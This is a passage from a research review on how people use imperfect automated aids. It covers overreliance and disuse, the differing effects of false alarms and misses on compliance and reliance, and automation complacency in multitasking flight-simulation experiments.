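The true harm may be larger, because the analysis may have excluded the people who deferred to the aid most. Hanshu Zhang and colleagues dropped four of the 36 participants for answering correctly on fewer than half of the hard trials where the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign of disengagement, but each trial had only two possible answers, so these participants gave the aid's wrong answer more often than the right one.

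In a second experiment with 36 other students, trials with each of the two aids and trials with no aid came in random order. Wrong advice from either aid now reduced efficiency on both easy and hard shapes. The researchers suggest that people had trouble keeping track of which aid was which and concentrated on whether each piece of advice was right.

In the first experiment, aided decisions were more efficient on hard shapes than on easy ones. This seems to contradict *Leaving money on the table*, but the two results can both hold because Zhang and colleagues compared people with their own unaided performance, while Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues compared them with the best possible use of the aid. Of the two people who each shifted by 0.6, the one with the harder task gains more from the aid (about 15 points, compared with 8 or 9) but also ends up further from the optimum.

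### Whether long experiments cause overreliance

People might defer to an aid more in experiments than at work because they grow tired of answering similar questions. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), using a real AI model, a simple statistical classifier that predicted a person's occupation from a short biography. Forty-seven participants read 50 biographies each and chose among five occupations. The experimenters arranged the biographies in blocks of five, with one wrong prediction in each block, and measured overreliance as the share of participants who agreed with the wrong prediction.

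Agreement with wrong predictions generally rose over the series. Among people who did everything in one session without explanations of the predictions, the fitted rate rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the tenth. People also spent less time on each biography later in the series. The blocks were in random order, so harder biographies at the end can't explain the change.

To test whether session length was responsible, the experimenters had some participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. The results were inconclusive. Average overreliance per person did not differ reliably between the two arrangements, and in the analysis by block it was higher with short sessions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. Growing trust in the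 model would explain the rise in overreliance just as well as fatigue.

The rise over the series suggests that people changed how they worked. But the experiment had no group without the model, so the level of agreement doesn't show how many mistakes the model caused.

### Disuse on average, errors when the aid is wrong

People can underuse an aid on average and still often agree with it when it is wrong, because a good aid is right on most trials. For example, a person with an unaided d′ of 2 might judge 1,000 images from the dot task with the aid, which is right on 933 of them and wrong on 67.

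| What the person does | Correct on the 933 where the aid is right | Correct on the 67 where it is wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 785 | 56 | 841 |
| Flips a coin when they disagree | 859 | 28 | 887 |
| Always follows the aid | 933 | 0 | 933 |
| Uses the best criterion after each verdict | 924 | 25 | 949 |

Over all 1,000 images, the coin-flipper rejects 74 good corrections and accepts 28 bad ones, so they would do better to defer to the aid more often. An experimenter who looked only at the 67 images might instead diagnose serious overreliance, because the coin-flipper gets 28 of them right with the aid and 56 without it.

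The best user gets even fewer of the 67 right than the coin-flipper. Agreement with wrong advice is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of overreliance, since people who use a good aid well will often accept its wrong advice too. They can't tell in advance which verdicts are wrong, and if they rejected more of the wrong ones, they would also reject more of the correct ones.

People can over-rely on an aid in some cases even when the average shows disuse. If they sometimes adopt the aid's answer whatever they see, as in Tikhomirov and colleagues' mixture, they will accept some answers that the evidence should have led them to reject. A group that defers too little on average may also include a few people who hardly look at the images. To find these cases, an experimenter needs each person's unaided accuracy, a measure of how clear the evidence was on each trial, and a count of the wrong verdicts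 each person accepted.

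## Experiments that pair alerts with a tracking task

A poor aid can harm people's judgments about whatever it monitors and draw their attention away from their other work. Researchers measure both effects by pairing a monitoring task, supported by an alert, with a task that needs constant steering. Participants usually steer with a joystick or in simulated flight, though Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, used a simulated agricultural vehicle. Typically, the alert's errors are mostly false alarms for one group and mostly misses for another. The most informative experiments add a group with a perfect aid and a group with no aid.

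Meyer's distinction suggests that people respond to alerts and silences separately. If so, false alarms should slow responses to alerts, but people should steer as well before an alert as they would with a perfect aid. Misses should make steering worse without slowing responses to alerts.

### From drone gauges to a joystick and a dial

Dixon and Wickens looked for these effects in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Pilots flew a simulated drone between waypoints and searched for targets while watching four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it registered a failure, whether or not one had occurred. The gauges had green and red zones, so checking them required a glance but little thought.

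Dixon and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a higher miss rate changed only the measures of reliance, while a higher false-alarm rate seemed to change both compliance and reliance. The evidence that false alarms affected reliance was weak, because participants in these early drone studies typically met only two or three more errors of one kind than of the other, and the measures of the other tasks were not very sensitive. Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking and saw a similar trend, but also lacked statistical power. In a harder version of the mission, where the unreliable aid searched for targets instead of monitoring the gauges, false alarms disrupted the other work at least as much as misses did. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) also used this kind of aid to study task priorities.

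The joystick experiment described at the start was an attempt to settle the matter. Tracking a drifting ball gave a continuous score, and each imperfect aid was scripted to make 32 errors of a single kind over 80 trials. The researchers divided 32 students into four equal groups and later dropped one member of the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking. They told the two groups with imperfect aids which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

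| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy | – | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Key presses after true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Key presses after false alerts | – | – | 35% | – |
| No key press when silence was right | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| No key press when silence was wrong | – | – | – | 5% |
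| Sensitivity on the dial task (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after true alerts | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The original text gives the tracking errors for no aid and the perfect aid the other way round, but it also describes tracking with the perfect aid as better, so the two numbers appear to have changed places.)

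The miss-prone group behaved much as the theory predicts. They responded to alerts in 0.37 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect aid. That is hardly enough time to look down and see whether a reading is in range, so they probably trusted the alerts without checking. They also monitored the readings closely when the aid was silent, and caught 95% of the failures it missed. Monitoring this closely seems to have made their tracking worse.

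The group whose aid was prone to false alarms took more than four times as long to respond to a true alert as the group with the perfect aid. This is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who get false alerts learn to respond late to real ones or ignore them. The group still pressed the key after 35% of the false alerts. An unbiased person with the unaided group's sensitivity (d′ = 3.03) would wrongly report a failure on only about 6% of trials without one. The alerts therefore seem to have caused many commission errors, even though people took time to check.

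This group did worse than the unaided group on both the dial and the ball, so either they used the aid badly or the voice was too intrusive to ignore. The perfect aid made responses faster but did not reliably improve d′. Although participants knew it was perfect, they still reported failures on 7% of the trials that had none.

### Do false alarms reduce reliance on silence?

The most disputed number in the table is the false-alarm-prone group's tracking error of 243. It covers only the seconds before any alert or failure, when this group had no need to look at the dial, so it should have matched the perfect-aid group's 98. The result was the same in the few trials with no failure and no alert. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms lower both compliance and reliance, while misses lower only reliance, and that false alarms are the more harmful error overall. (The difference in tracking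 between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, so the evidence for greater overall harm comes mainly from the dial task.)

One possible reason is that participants distrusted the aid's silence. A false alarm is easy to notice because the voice sounds while the dial is within range, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the screen flashes red. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people who keep noticing false alarms may come to see the aid as generally error-prone and stop trusting its silence too. That would be disuse, since by the middle of the session a participant would have seen about 20 failures and the aid would have announced all of them.

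The number of alerts is another possible explanation, since this group heard the voice on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the group with the perfect aid and 8 for the group with the miss-prone aid. Sudden sounds can pull attention away from tracking. However, the tracking score covered only the time before the voice sounded, at least 18 seconds after any alert in the previous trial. A direct interruption could hardly have lasted that long, though waiting for the next alert might have distracted participants.

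Participants might also have looked at the dial early to prepare for a check. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because preparation should have sped up responses to alerts, and this group responded slowly. But the group may still have been faster than it would have been without preparing, which nobody measured. Preparing would also have been sensible, because the aid raised an alert on nine trials in ten, almost every alert was worth checking, and the safe range stayed the same throughout the trial. A participant could do the arithmetic in advance and then only have to read the needle when the voice sounded. Looking at the dial early would harm tracking during silence even if the participant fully trusted that silence meant no failure.

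The size of the effect on reliance therefore depends on how one measures reliance. One measure is how often people left the key alone when the aid was correctly silent. The false-alarm-prone group did so on 92% of trials, almost the same as the perfect-aid group's 93%, while the miss-prone group did so on 82%. By this measure, false alarms affected compliance and misses affected reliance in the joystick experiment. False alarms appear to affect both only when reliance is measured by the tracking score.

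The agreement rates also bear on whether a single level of trust controls both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues point out that their main pattern could still come from one underlying process. But the miss-prone group complied more after true alerts and relied less during correct silences. If trust were the only cause, and more of it always increased both responses, that group should also have relied more. Something specific to alerts and silences must therefore also have affected the responses.

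### The same question without a tracking task

Wiczorek and colleagues found that false alarms lowered reliance in their experiment with blurred images, where previewing a dial could not have affected the result. People relied on green cues when PPV was 95%, but showed no measurable reliance when it was 75%. Compliance did not vary detectably with NPV, but with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

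The green cues were wrong about as often for the participants who ignored them as for the others, but the number of false alarms differed greatly between the groups. Over 100 aided trials, the aid with the 75% PPV gave about 4 wrong green cues (misses) and 15 wrong red ones (false alarms), while the aid with the 95% PPV gave about 5 misses and 2 false alarms.

This result is harder to explain by how noticeable false alarms are, because every trial had a visible cue, red or green, and feedback told participants about both kinds of mistake. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to mistakes that follow an alert. They also consider that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so that any loss of trust affects reliance first. The payoffs gave no reason for this fear, since participants lost 10 points for every wrong answer, but the response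 buttons were labelled "threat" and "no threat", and missing a threat may have sounded worse than raising a false alarm.

The lower overall quality of the aid with the 75% PPV can't fully explain the result either, because the aids in the NPV comparison differed just as much in quality and compliance stayed about the same. To explain both comparisons, a general impression of quality would have to influence reliance but not compliance.

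### Trust, risk and equally noticeable errors

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016). Eighty-eight participants did a flight simulation as their main task and responded to a signalling system as a secondary task. Every participant used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Half of the participants worked under high risk and half under low risk.

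As the independence view predicts, lower reliability reduced compliance only in the false-alarm-prone group and reliance only in the miss-prone group. The sample was larger than Dixon and colleagues', and each person used both a better and a worse version of the same kind of aid, which keeps differences between people from obscuring the effect. However, even the better version made errors. If the first few false alarms cause most of the drop in reliance, comparing 90% with 60% reliability would not reveal that drop, but a comparison with a perfect aid would.

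Chancey also tested whether the errors affected behaviour by changing trust. He used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, here trust. Following a theory by John Lee and Katrina See, he asked participants about three grounds for trust: how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. In the high-risk groups, false alarms affected compliance through beliefs about the system's purpose, and reliance through beliefs about how it worked. Misses did not affect reliance through any form of trust.

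False alarms affected reliance through trust but had no overall effect on reliance, which can happen if another effect offsets this one. For example, false alarms might lower someone's faith in the system while also showing them that it reacts to the slightest sign of trouble, which is a reason to believe that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. The analysis doesn't establish that this happened, but it does show why separate behaviours need not come from separate kinds of trust. Misses could reduce reliance without changing people's attitudes if people notice that they have to look for themselves.

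In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made misses and false alarms equally noticeable while 68 participants monitored simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms, but compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one. Trust therefore can't explain the difference in behaviour.

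Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The aids were either perfect or 70% reliable, and trust grew during the session only with the perfect aid. Yamani measured compliance and reliance by how often operators agreed with the aid, and found that trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. That differs from Chancey's result for false alarms, though both found that misses can reduce reliance without trust mediating the effect. Trust generally seems to predict behavior poorly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed correlations between trust and dependence and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

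Jackson and colleagues' results weaken the idea that false alarms do more harm simply because people notice them more, but they don't refute Dixon and colleagues. Reliance can be higher with a false-alarm-prone aid than with a miss-prone one even if false alarms also lower reliance, but by less than misses do. In the joystick experiment, the tracking difference that prompted the dispute was between the false-alarm-prone aid and a perfect one. The data from that experiment also show that agreement rates can stay the same while people put much more effort into checking.

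A loss of trust can spread beyond what caused it. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) asked participants to monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone lowered their trust in, and use of, another drone that was perfectly reliable. It is therefore plausible that a machine's false alerts could also make people distrust it when it gives no alert.

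These studies give strong evidence that false alarms lower compliance and that misses lower reliance. None found that misses clearly lowered compliance. The evidence that false alarms also lower reliance is mixed, and is strongest in experiments that measured effort or a shift in criterion. An operator can agree with a silent aid as often as before while looking at the display twice as much, and only some measures would detect the extra looking.

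### A lower threshold in the cockpit

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots tracked better with an alert that gave more false alarms, whereas the joystick experiment suggests that many false alarms harm the other task. Average tracking error was 245 for the 12 pilots whose alert had a lower threshold, and therefore more false alarms, and 274 for the 12 who used the neutral alert, which had equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

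The sizes of the changes largely explain the difference. With the plain on-off alert, lowering the threshold reduced PPV only slightly, from 78% to 72%, while NPV rose from 71% to 82%. Pilots therefore had slightly less reason to obey alerts and considerably more reason to rely on the absence of one. Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of only 56%, and it looked most harmful when compared with an aid that made no errors. A designer who accepts a few false alarms to remove misses may well free up attention for other work. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit would persist at a much lower threshold, especially where real conflicts are rare and most alerts would be false.

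The pilots also judged conflicts much better with the lower threshold (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89), although the alert itself was barely more sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who responded more slowly gave each conflict more time to develop, which made it easier to judge. But the lower threshold slowed responses only when tracking was easy or when the alert could also report a possible conflict, not overall, so they admit that most of the improvement remains unexplained. Different pilots took part in the two experiments, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups, although their backgrounds were similar.

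Response times to missed conflicts should have shown whether the pilots relied more on the alert. For the on-off alert, however, Wickens and Colcombe report in their results that both compliance and reliance were higher with the lower threshold, then say in their discussion that the response times indicated lower reliance. Because these statements contradict each other, the improvement in tracking is better evidence of greater reliance than the response times are.

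The cockpit experiments also provide evidence on whether frequent alerts are disruptive in themselves, because pilots received some alerts by voice and others as a coloured border around the traffic display. With the neutral alert, the voice improved detection, raising d′ from 1.37 to 2.14, and did not affect tracking. With the lower threshold, detection was nearly as good with either kind of alert, but tracking was slightly worse with the voice (an error of 250, compared with 239). Although only marginally significant, this tracking difference fits the idea that spoken alerts help people do two things at once until they become frequent enough to interrupt.

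### Learning to stop checking

Most of these experiments compare averages over a whole session, which hides what people learn during it. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students complete 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair while also checking four photographs and reporting a threat if any of them showed a person. They could see only one task at a time, and switching between them took half a second.

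A scripted aid announced "danger" or "safe" on each trial. It correctly announced "danger" 21 times and "safe" 59 times, with 11 misses and 9 false alarms. Overall, it was right 80% of the time. Its "danger" announcements were right 70% of the time (PPV), and its "safe" announcements 84% of the time (NPV). The experimenters did not tell participants any of this, but gave feedback on performance after every trial.

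Opening the photographs was a separate action, so Schuler and Yang could distinguish following the aid without checking from agreeing with it after checking. They defined blind compliance as reporting a threat after an alert without opening the photographs, and blind reliance as reporting nothing after an all-clear without opening them. Both increased over the four quarters of the session.

| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
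|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | 29% | 42% | 53% | 54% |
| Blind reliance | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Tracking score | 156 | 182 | 200 | 202 |
| Threat detection score | 102 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Time spent on the tracking display | 89% | 92% | 94% | 94% |

The scoring gives a rough way to tell whether this was growing overreliance or people were learning to use their time better. Tracking earned up to 10 points a trial. Correctly reporting a threat earned 5 points minus half a point for each second it took, correctly deciding not to report one earned 5, and any wrong decision earned nothing. A check seems to have taken about two seconds, judging by the time people spent away from tracking.

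After an alert, such a check would save 5 points in the 30% of cases where the alert was false and lose 1 point through delay in the other 70%, an average gain of 0.8 points on the detection task. After an all-clear, it would recover about 4 points in the 16% of cases where the aid had missed a threat, an average gain of about 0.6 points. A check was therefore worthwhile only if two seconds away from the joystick reduced the tracking score by less than these gains.

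In the last quarter, the average participant followed about two more alerts and four more all-clears without checking than in the first quarter. If all of these replaced checks, the threat detection score would be expected to fall by about 4 points. It fell by about 3, which was too small a drop for Schuler and Yang to count as a change. Over the same period, the tracking score rose by 46 points. Much of that gain must have come from practice with the joystick, but if more than a tenth of it came from checking less, participants gained more points than they lost by doing so.

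So the change was probably an improvement by the experimenters' standards. It would look like overreliance if missing a threat were much more harmful than a few moments of poor tracking, as it might be for someone operating a real surveillance drone. The experiment had no group that kept checking throughout, so it can't show how much of the tracking gain came from the extra time spent on tracking.

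Participants were also more divided than the averages suggest. Few individuals matched their rates of blind following to the aid's rates of being right, although the group averages seemed to be moving towards such probability matching. By the last quarter, about 16 of the 41 blindly followed more than 90% of alerts and about 15 blindly followed fewer than 10%. For all-clears, the number who nearly always followed blindly rose from 8 to 20, while the number who hardly ever did went from 9 to 6, a change too small to be reliable.

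Schuler and Yang call the lowest rates "extreme disuse", but this label covers very different behaviors. A person who opens the photographs after every alert has a blind compliance of zero, and so does one who ignores every alert. The person who checks is still using the alert to decide when to look. When three in ten alerts are wrong, checking the alerts and trusting the all-clears is a reasonable strategy, and it may partly explain why more people showed extreme blind obedience to all-clears than to alerts.

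### The 70% break-even point

Schuler and Yang consider the move towards blind use logical because their aid's reliability exceeded a well-known threshold of 70%. The threshold comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), a synthesis of the literature by Wickens and Dixon.

Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 data points from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. For each point, they compared performance with and without the aid, then fitted a line relating the difference to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 0.70. Below that, people did worse on average with an aid than without one.

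The threshold describes how people behave with poor aids, not a limit on how useful an aid can be. People do worse with a bad aid because they keep depending on it when they could ignore it. Wickens and Dixon compare this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver", according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*. That paper also describes people deferring to automation even when they could judge better alone.

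Later papers disagree about the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe cite the synthesis for a threshold of around 75%, or a d′ of 1.35, while Zhang and colleagues put it between 70% and 75%. The neutral cockpit alert, with 75% accuracy and a d′ of 1.33, is borderline by the first version and worthwhile by the second. Wickens and Colcombe had no unaided group, so their results can't show which version is right.

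The joystick experiment includes that comparison, and its 60%-reliable aids lowered performance on average, as the threshold predicts. The false-alarm-prone aid reduced d′ on the dial task from 3.03 to 2.04, while the miss-prone aid's d′ of 2.61 was not reliably different from the unaided score. Two equally reliable aids can therefore differ greatly in how much they harm performance. After its rare alerts, the miss-prone aid even made people faster than the unaided group.

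Accuracy above 70% does not guarantee a benefit either. Wiczorek and colleagues' weaker aids were right about 81% of the time, but participants who had already had some practice scored a d′ of 1.41 without the aid and 1.46 with it, which was no reliable gain. They had no second task, so the aid could help them only by improving their judgments. The 60% aid in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments also failed to improve sensitivity, but people who could take their time over a single task largely managed to ignore it.

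A fixed percentage is also misleading when most cases have no problem. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, an aid that always announced "safe" would have been right on 68 of 100 trials, just below the 70% threshold, without giving any information. The threshold averages over fault rates, unaided skill and the effort of checking, so it is best used as a warning that people often fail to ignore a poor aid.

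## Experiments on failures missed while monitoring several tasks

Most of the tracking experiments used short trials, an audible alert and quick feedback. Cockpit automation, by contrast, may manage a system for hours without giving any signal, even when it fails. To study this, researchers let a computer take over one of several tasks and count how many of its failures people notice. The computer's failures are all misses, so these experiments test only reliance.

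Many of these experiments use versions of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a set of cockpit-like tasks from NASA that share one screen. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* describes the open-source version. Participants use a joystick to keep a circle near the centre of a cross-hair. In the fuel task, they switch pumps on and off between six tanks to keep two of the tanks at the right level. They also watch gauges and press the matching key when a pointer strays too far from the middle. The full battery adds a radio task, in which participants listen for their own call sign and retune a radio as instructed.

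Researchers score tracking and fuel management by how far people stray from the ideal, and gauge monitoring by the share of problems people miss. Tracking requires almost constant attention, but people need only glance at the gauges while the pointers stay near the middle, so the gauges are easy to neglect.

### Constant and alternating reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for four 30-minute sessions while a computer routine handled the gauges. The routine, which was not an AI system, detected and corrected malfunctions at a preset success rate, and participants had to notice the ones it missed and step in. Diagnostic aids usually don't correct the faults they detect, but as with such an aid, participants had to decide whether to look at the gauges when nothing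 seemed to be wrong.

The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it handled, followed one of three schedules. Prinzel (2002) gives the levels in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*.

| Schedule | Reliability | Malfunctions left to the person, out of every 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 |
| Alternating every ten minutes | 87.5%, then 56.25%, or the reverse | 2, then 7, or the reverse |

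After about 20 minutes with the automation, people noticed far fewer of its failures if its reliability was constant than if it alternated between high and low. Prinzel reports that detection was equally poor at high and low constant reliability, and that it didn't matter whether the alternating schedule began high or low. But the experiment averaged only about 13 people per schedule, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two constant levels. Merritt and colleagues summarise the same experiment as showing the most complacency when reliability was both high and constant. They also cite another experiment in which people noticed more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they monitored without automation.

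The poor performance with low constant reliability is the most surprising result. This automation left nearly half of all malfunctions to the participants, so they could hardly have thought it was close to perfect. Prinzel explains the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people accept a first impression of something without much thought and don't reconsider it as long as they keep encountering it in the same form. Alternating reliability might have prevented such an impression from becoming fixed. It's also possible that a sudden run of uncorrected malfunctions caught people's attention and made them check the gauges again.

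People may notice a larger share of the automation's failures and still miss just as many, if there are more failures to notice. Suppose there are 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. Over 20 minutes, the alternating routine leaves nine to the person, while the constant high-reliability routine leaves four. If people noticed 70% of the nine and 30% of the four, they would miss about three in each case. A designer would therefore gain little by periodically making good automation less reliable to keep people alert.

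### The same gauges with nothing else to do

In a follow-up experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task. People now detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the automation's reliability had no effect.

This contrast made the second task central to the idea of complacency. It shows that people could recognise the malfunctions when they had time to look, and that reliable automation alone doesn't make them careless. It also offers an explanation for an earlier result. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an aid that advised them on avoiding collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, which one would not expect if complacency had been building up.

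According to Prinzel, Parasuraman and colleagues thought that Thackray and Touchstone's session was too short and that participants had only one monitoring task. The second reason is more convincing, because the session lasted as long as the four 1993 sessions combined.

However, the contrast alone doesn't show that people with several tasks checked too little, since even an ideal operator would look more often with nothing else to do. But an ideal operator who knew the failure rates would not have produced the difference between schedules. The automation missed an average of 7 malfunctions in 16 for people with low constant reliability, compared with 4.5 for people on the alternating schedule. Both groups had the same tracking and fuel tasks, so the low constant reliability group had at least as much reason to check, but they noticed fewer failures.

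Rarity can't explain the difference between constant and alternating reliability either, because the automation missed more malfunctions at low constant reliability than on the alternating schedule. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, note that participants in the 1993 experiment detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges manually, and substantially fewer when automation monitored them while participants did their other tasks. Part of that drop might be due to rarity rather than trust, because automation that corrects most malfunctions leaves few for people to find, and people are generally worse at detecting rare signals.

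The position of the gauges seems to matter little. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison in 1997 with the gauges in the centre of the screen. Reliability was constant at 87.5% for half of the participants and alternated for the others. Detection was again poor when reliability was constant and better when it alternated. Merritt and colleagues list a second unsuccessful attempt to eliminate complacency by moving the gauges to the centre. They conclude that complacency is caused by where people direct their attention, not simply by where they look.

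In a larger experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training and varied the automation's reliability. High constant reliability increased complacency, which fits Merritt and colleagues' summary of the 1993 experiment better than Prinzel's. But Singh and colleagues define complacency as an inability to detect a malfunction, so they measured missed failures and inferred a lack of checking from them.

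### Rare failures, harder displays and experience

Automation that fails on one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than what pilots normally use. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours. No laboratory can reproduce that failure rate, but researchers can let people work with automation that seems perfect and then make it fail once.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two experiments in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The experiments also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which became worse as participants gained experience with the system and was also worse for displays that required more thought.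 Bailey's 2004 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to report the same experiments, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The decline with experience seems to contradict Thackray and Touchstone, whose participants responded faster to the second failure. This may be because those participants had already seen the aid fail, while someone who works with highly reliable automation mostly learns that checking finds nothing. Prinzel describes a similar pattern for trust, which often drops after a failure and recovers if no more follow.

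Wickens and Xu proposed in 2002 that the first failure lowers trust and dependence more than later ones do. The evidence for this "first failure effect" is limited. A 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people monitored automation for a single failure, supports the effect, but a 2002 experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu counts against it. If the effect is real, experiments with frequent failures mostly measure people who have already seen a failure, so they would underestimate how poorly people monitor before the first one.

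Testing a single failure gives only one observation per person, because the test can't be repeated once the person knows that the automation can fail. If 10 out of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A 1993-style session gives many more observations per person, but only by making failures unrealistically common. It is therefore hard to measure precisely how much worse people become at detecting failures as failures get rarer.

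The effect of display complexity has at least two possible explanations. A display that requires more thought takes longer to check, so people have good reason to check it less often while flying by hand. Or they may look just as often but misjudge what they see. Making the display easier to read could address both problems, whereas a warning to stay vigilant would at most make people look more often.

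Bailey and Scerbo also found that trust rose and monitoring got worse as reliability increased. Reliability could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that trust itself made people monitor less. Bailey's dissertation offers more direct evidence, because operators who reported trusting automation more, being more confident in it and using it more often were worse at monitoring overall. But this is still a correlation, and an experiment with military pilots found no link between trust and the use of automation.

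### Army aviators and their choice of automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did four trials of about five minutes each on the Army's version of the MATB, with all four tasks running at once and automation available for each. They could switch it on whenever they liked or after a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a threshold. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The experimenters set these levels by changing its speed and accuracy.

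The main measure was the share of time the automation was on, which Ranes and colleagues call reliance. This differs from reliance in Meyer's sense, because someone can switch automation on and still watch it closely.

Reliability had no detectable effect on how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. They might also have failed to notice the difference, since each trial was so short. Aviators who generally trusted technology more gave higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither measure of trust predicted how much they used the automation. When use was 10% higher, task scores were about one point higher on average. Ratings of mental workload hardly changed.

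Ranes and colleagues take the unchanged workload as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. Their eye-tracking recordings could help test this, but the analysis did not include them.

The sample is too small to show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation between a trust score and average automation use must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about four times in five. The repeated trials make it somewhat easier to detect an effect of trust ratings that changed from trial to trial, but not an effect of a fixed trait. Still, the result agrees with Patton and Wickens's review of trust and dependence.

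Across 68 trials, the experienced pilots switched on automation without a prompt 59 times for fuel management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for the radio and 24 times for the gauges. They usually automated the tasks that demanded the most continuous attention, which left them freer to watch the gauges. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, the gauges were automated and participants handled tracking and fuel management manually. Some of the complacency in earlier experiments may therefore come from a division of work that pilots would not have chosen.

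But the study didn't measure whether the aviators missed automation failures, so it can't show whether they were less complacent. Its trials were also shorter than the roughly 20 minutes it took for poor monitoring to appear in the 1993 experiment.

### Differences between people

If some people are especially prone to miss failures, an employer might be able to identify them in advance. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire on "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Most of its items are about trust in particular technologies, such as whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Prinzel describes only a modest relationship between complacency potential and poor monitoring.

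Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people online their own ten-item questionnaire about using and monitoring automation. Answers to the monitoring items correlated at −0.42 with complacency, which the researchers measured by asking how often respondents would check automation in imaginary scenarios. This accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. However, questions about attitudes to monitoring and about imagined monitoring are similar, so people may just have answered them consistently. The correlation with actual checking could be much weaker.

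People's confidence in their own ability to monitor may also matter. When Prinzel studied this using the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks, greater confidence reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited people's strategies for managing workload and increased other "hazardous states of awareness", such as preoccupation and excessive absorption in one task. Selecting people for confidence could therefore reduce complacency but increase these other problems.

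The ability to multitask is a more obvious candidate, because complacency depends so much on having other work. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines whether this ability changes the benefits and costs of supervising imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control. Strong multitaskers might have attention to spare for checking the automation. But they might also gain less from it, or use their spare attention to do even better on the manual tasks.

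Such a study needs far more than 17 participants, because it compares the effect of automation between different kinds of people. If half of the sample are strong multitaskers and half are weak, the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, so estimating it as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people.

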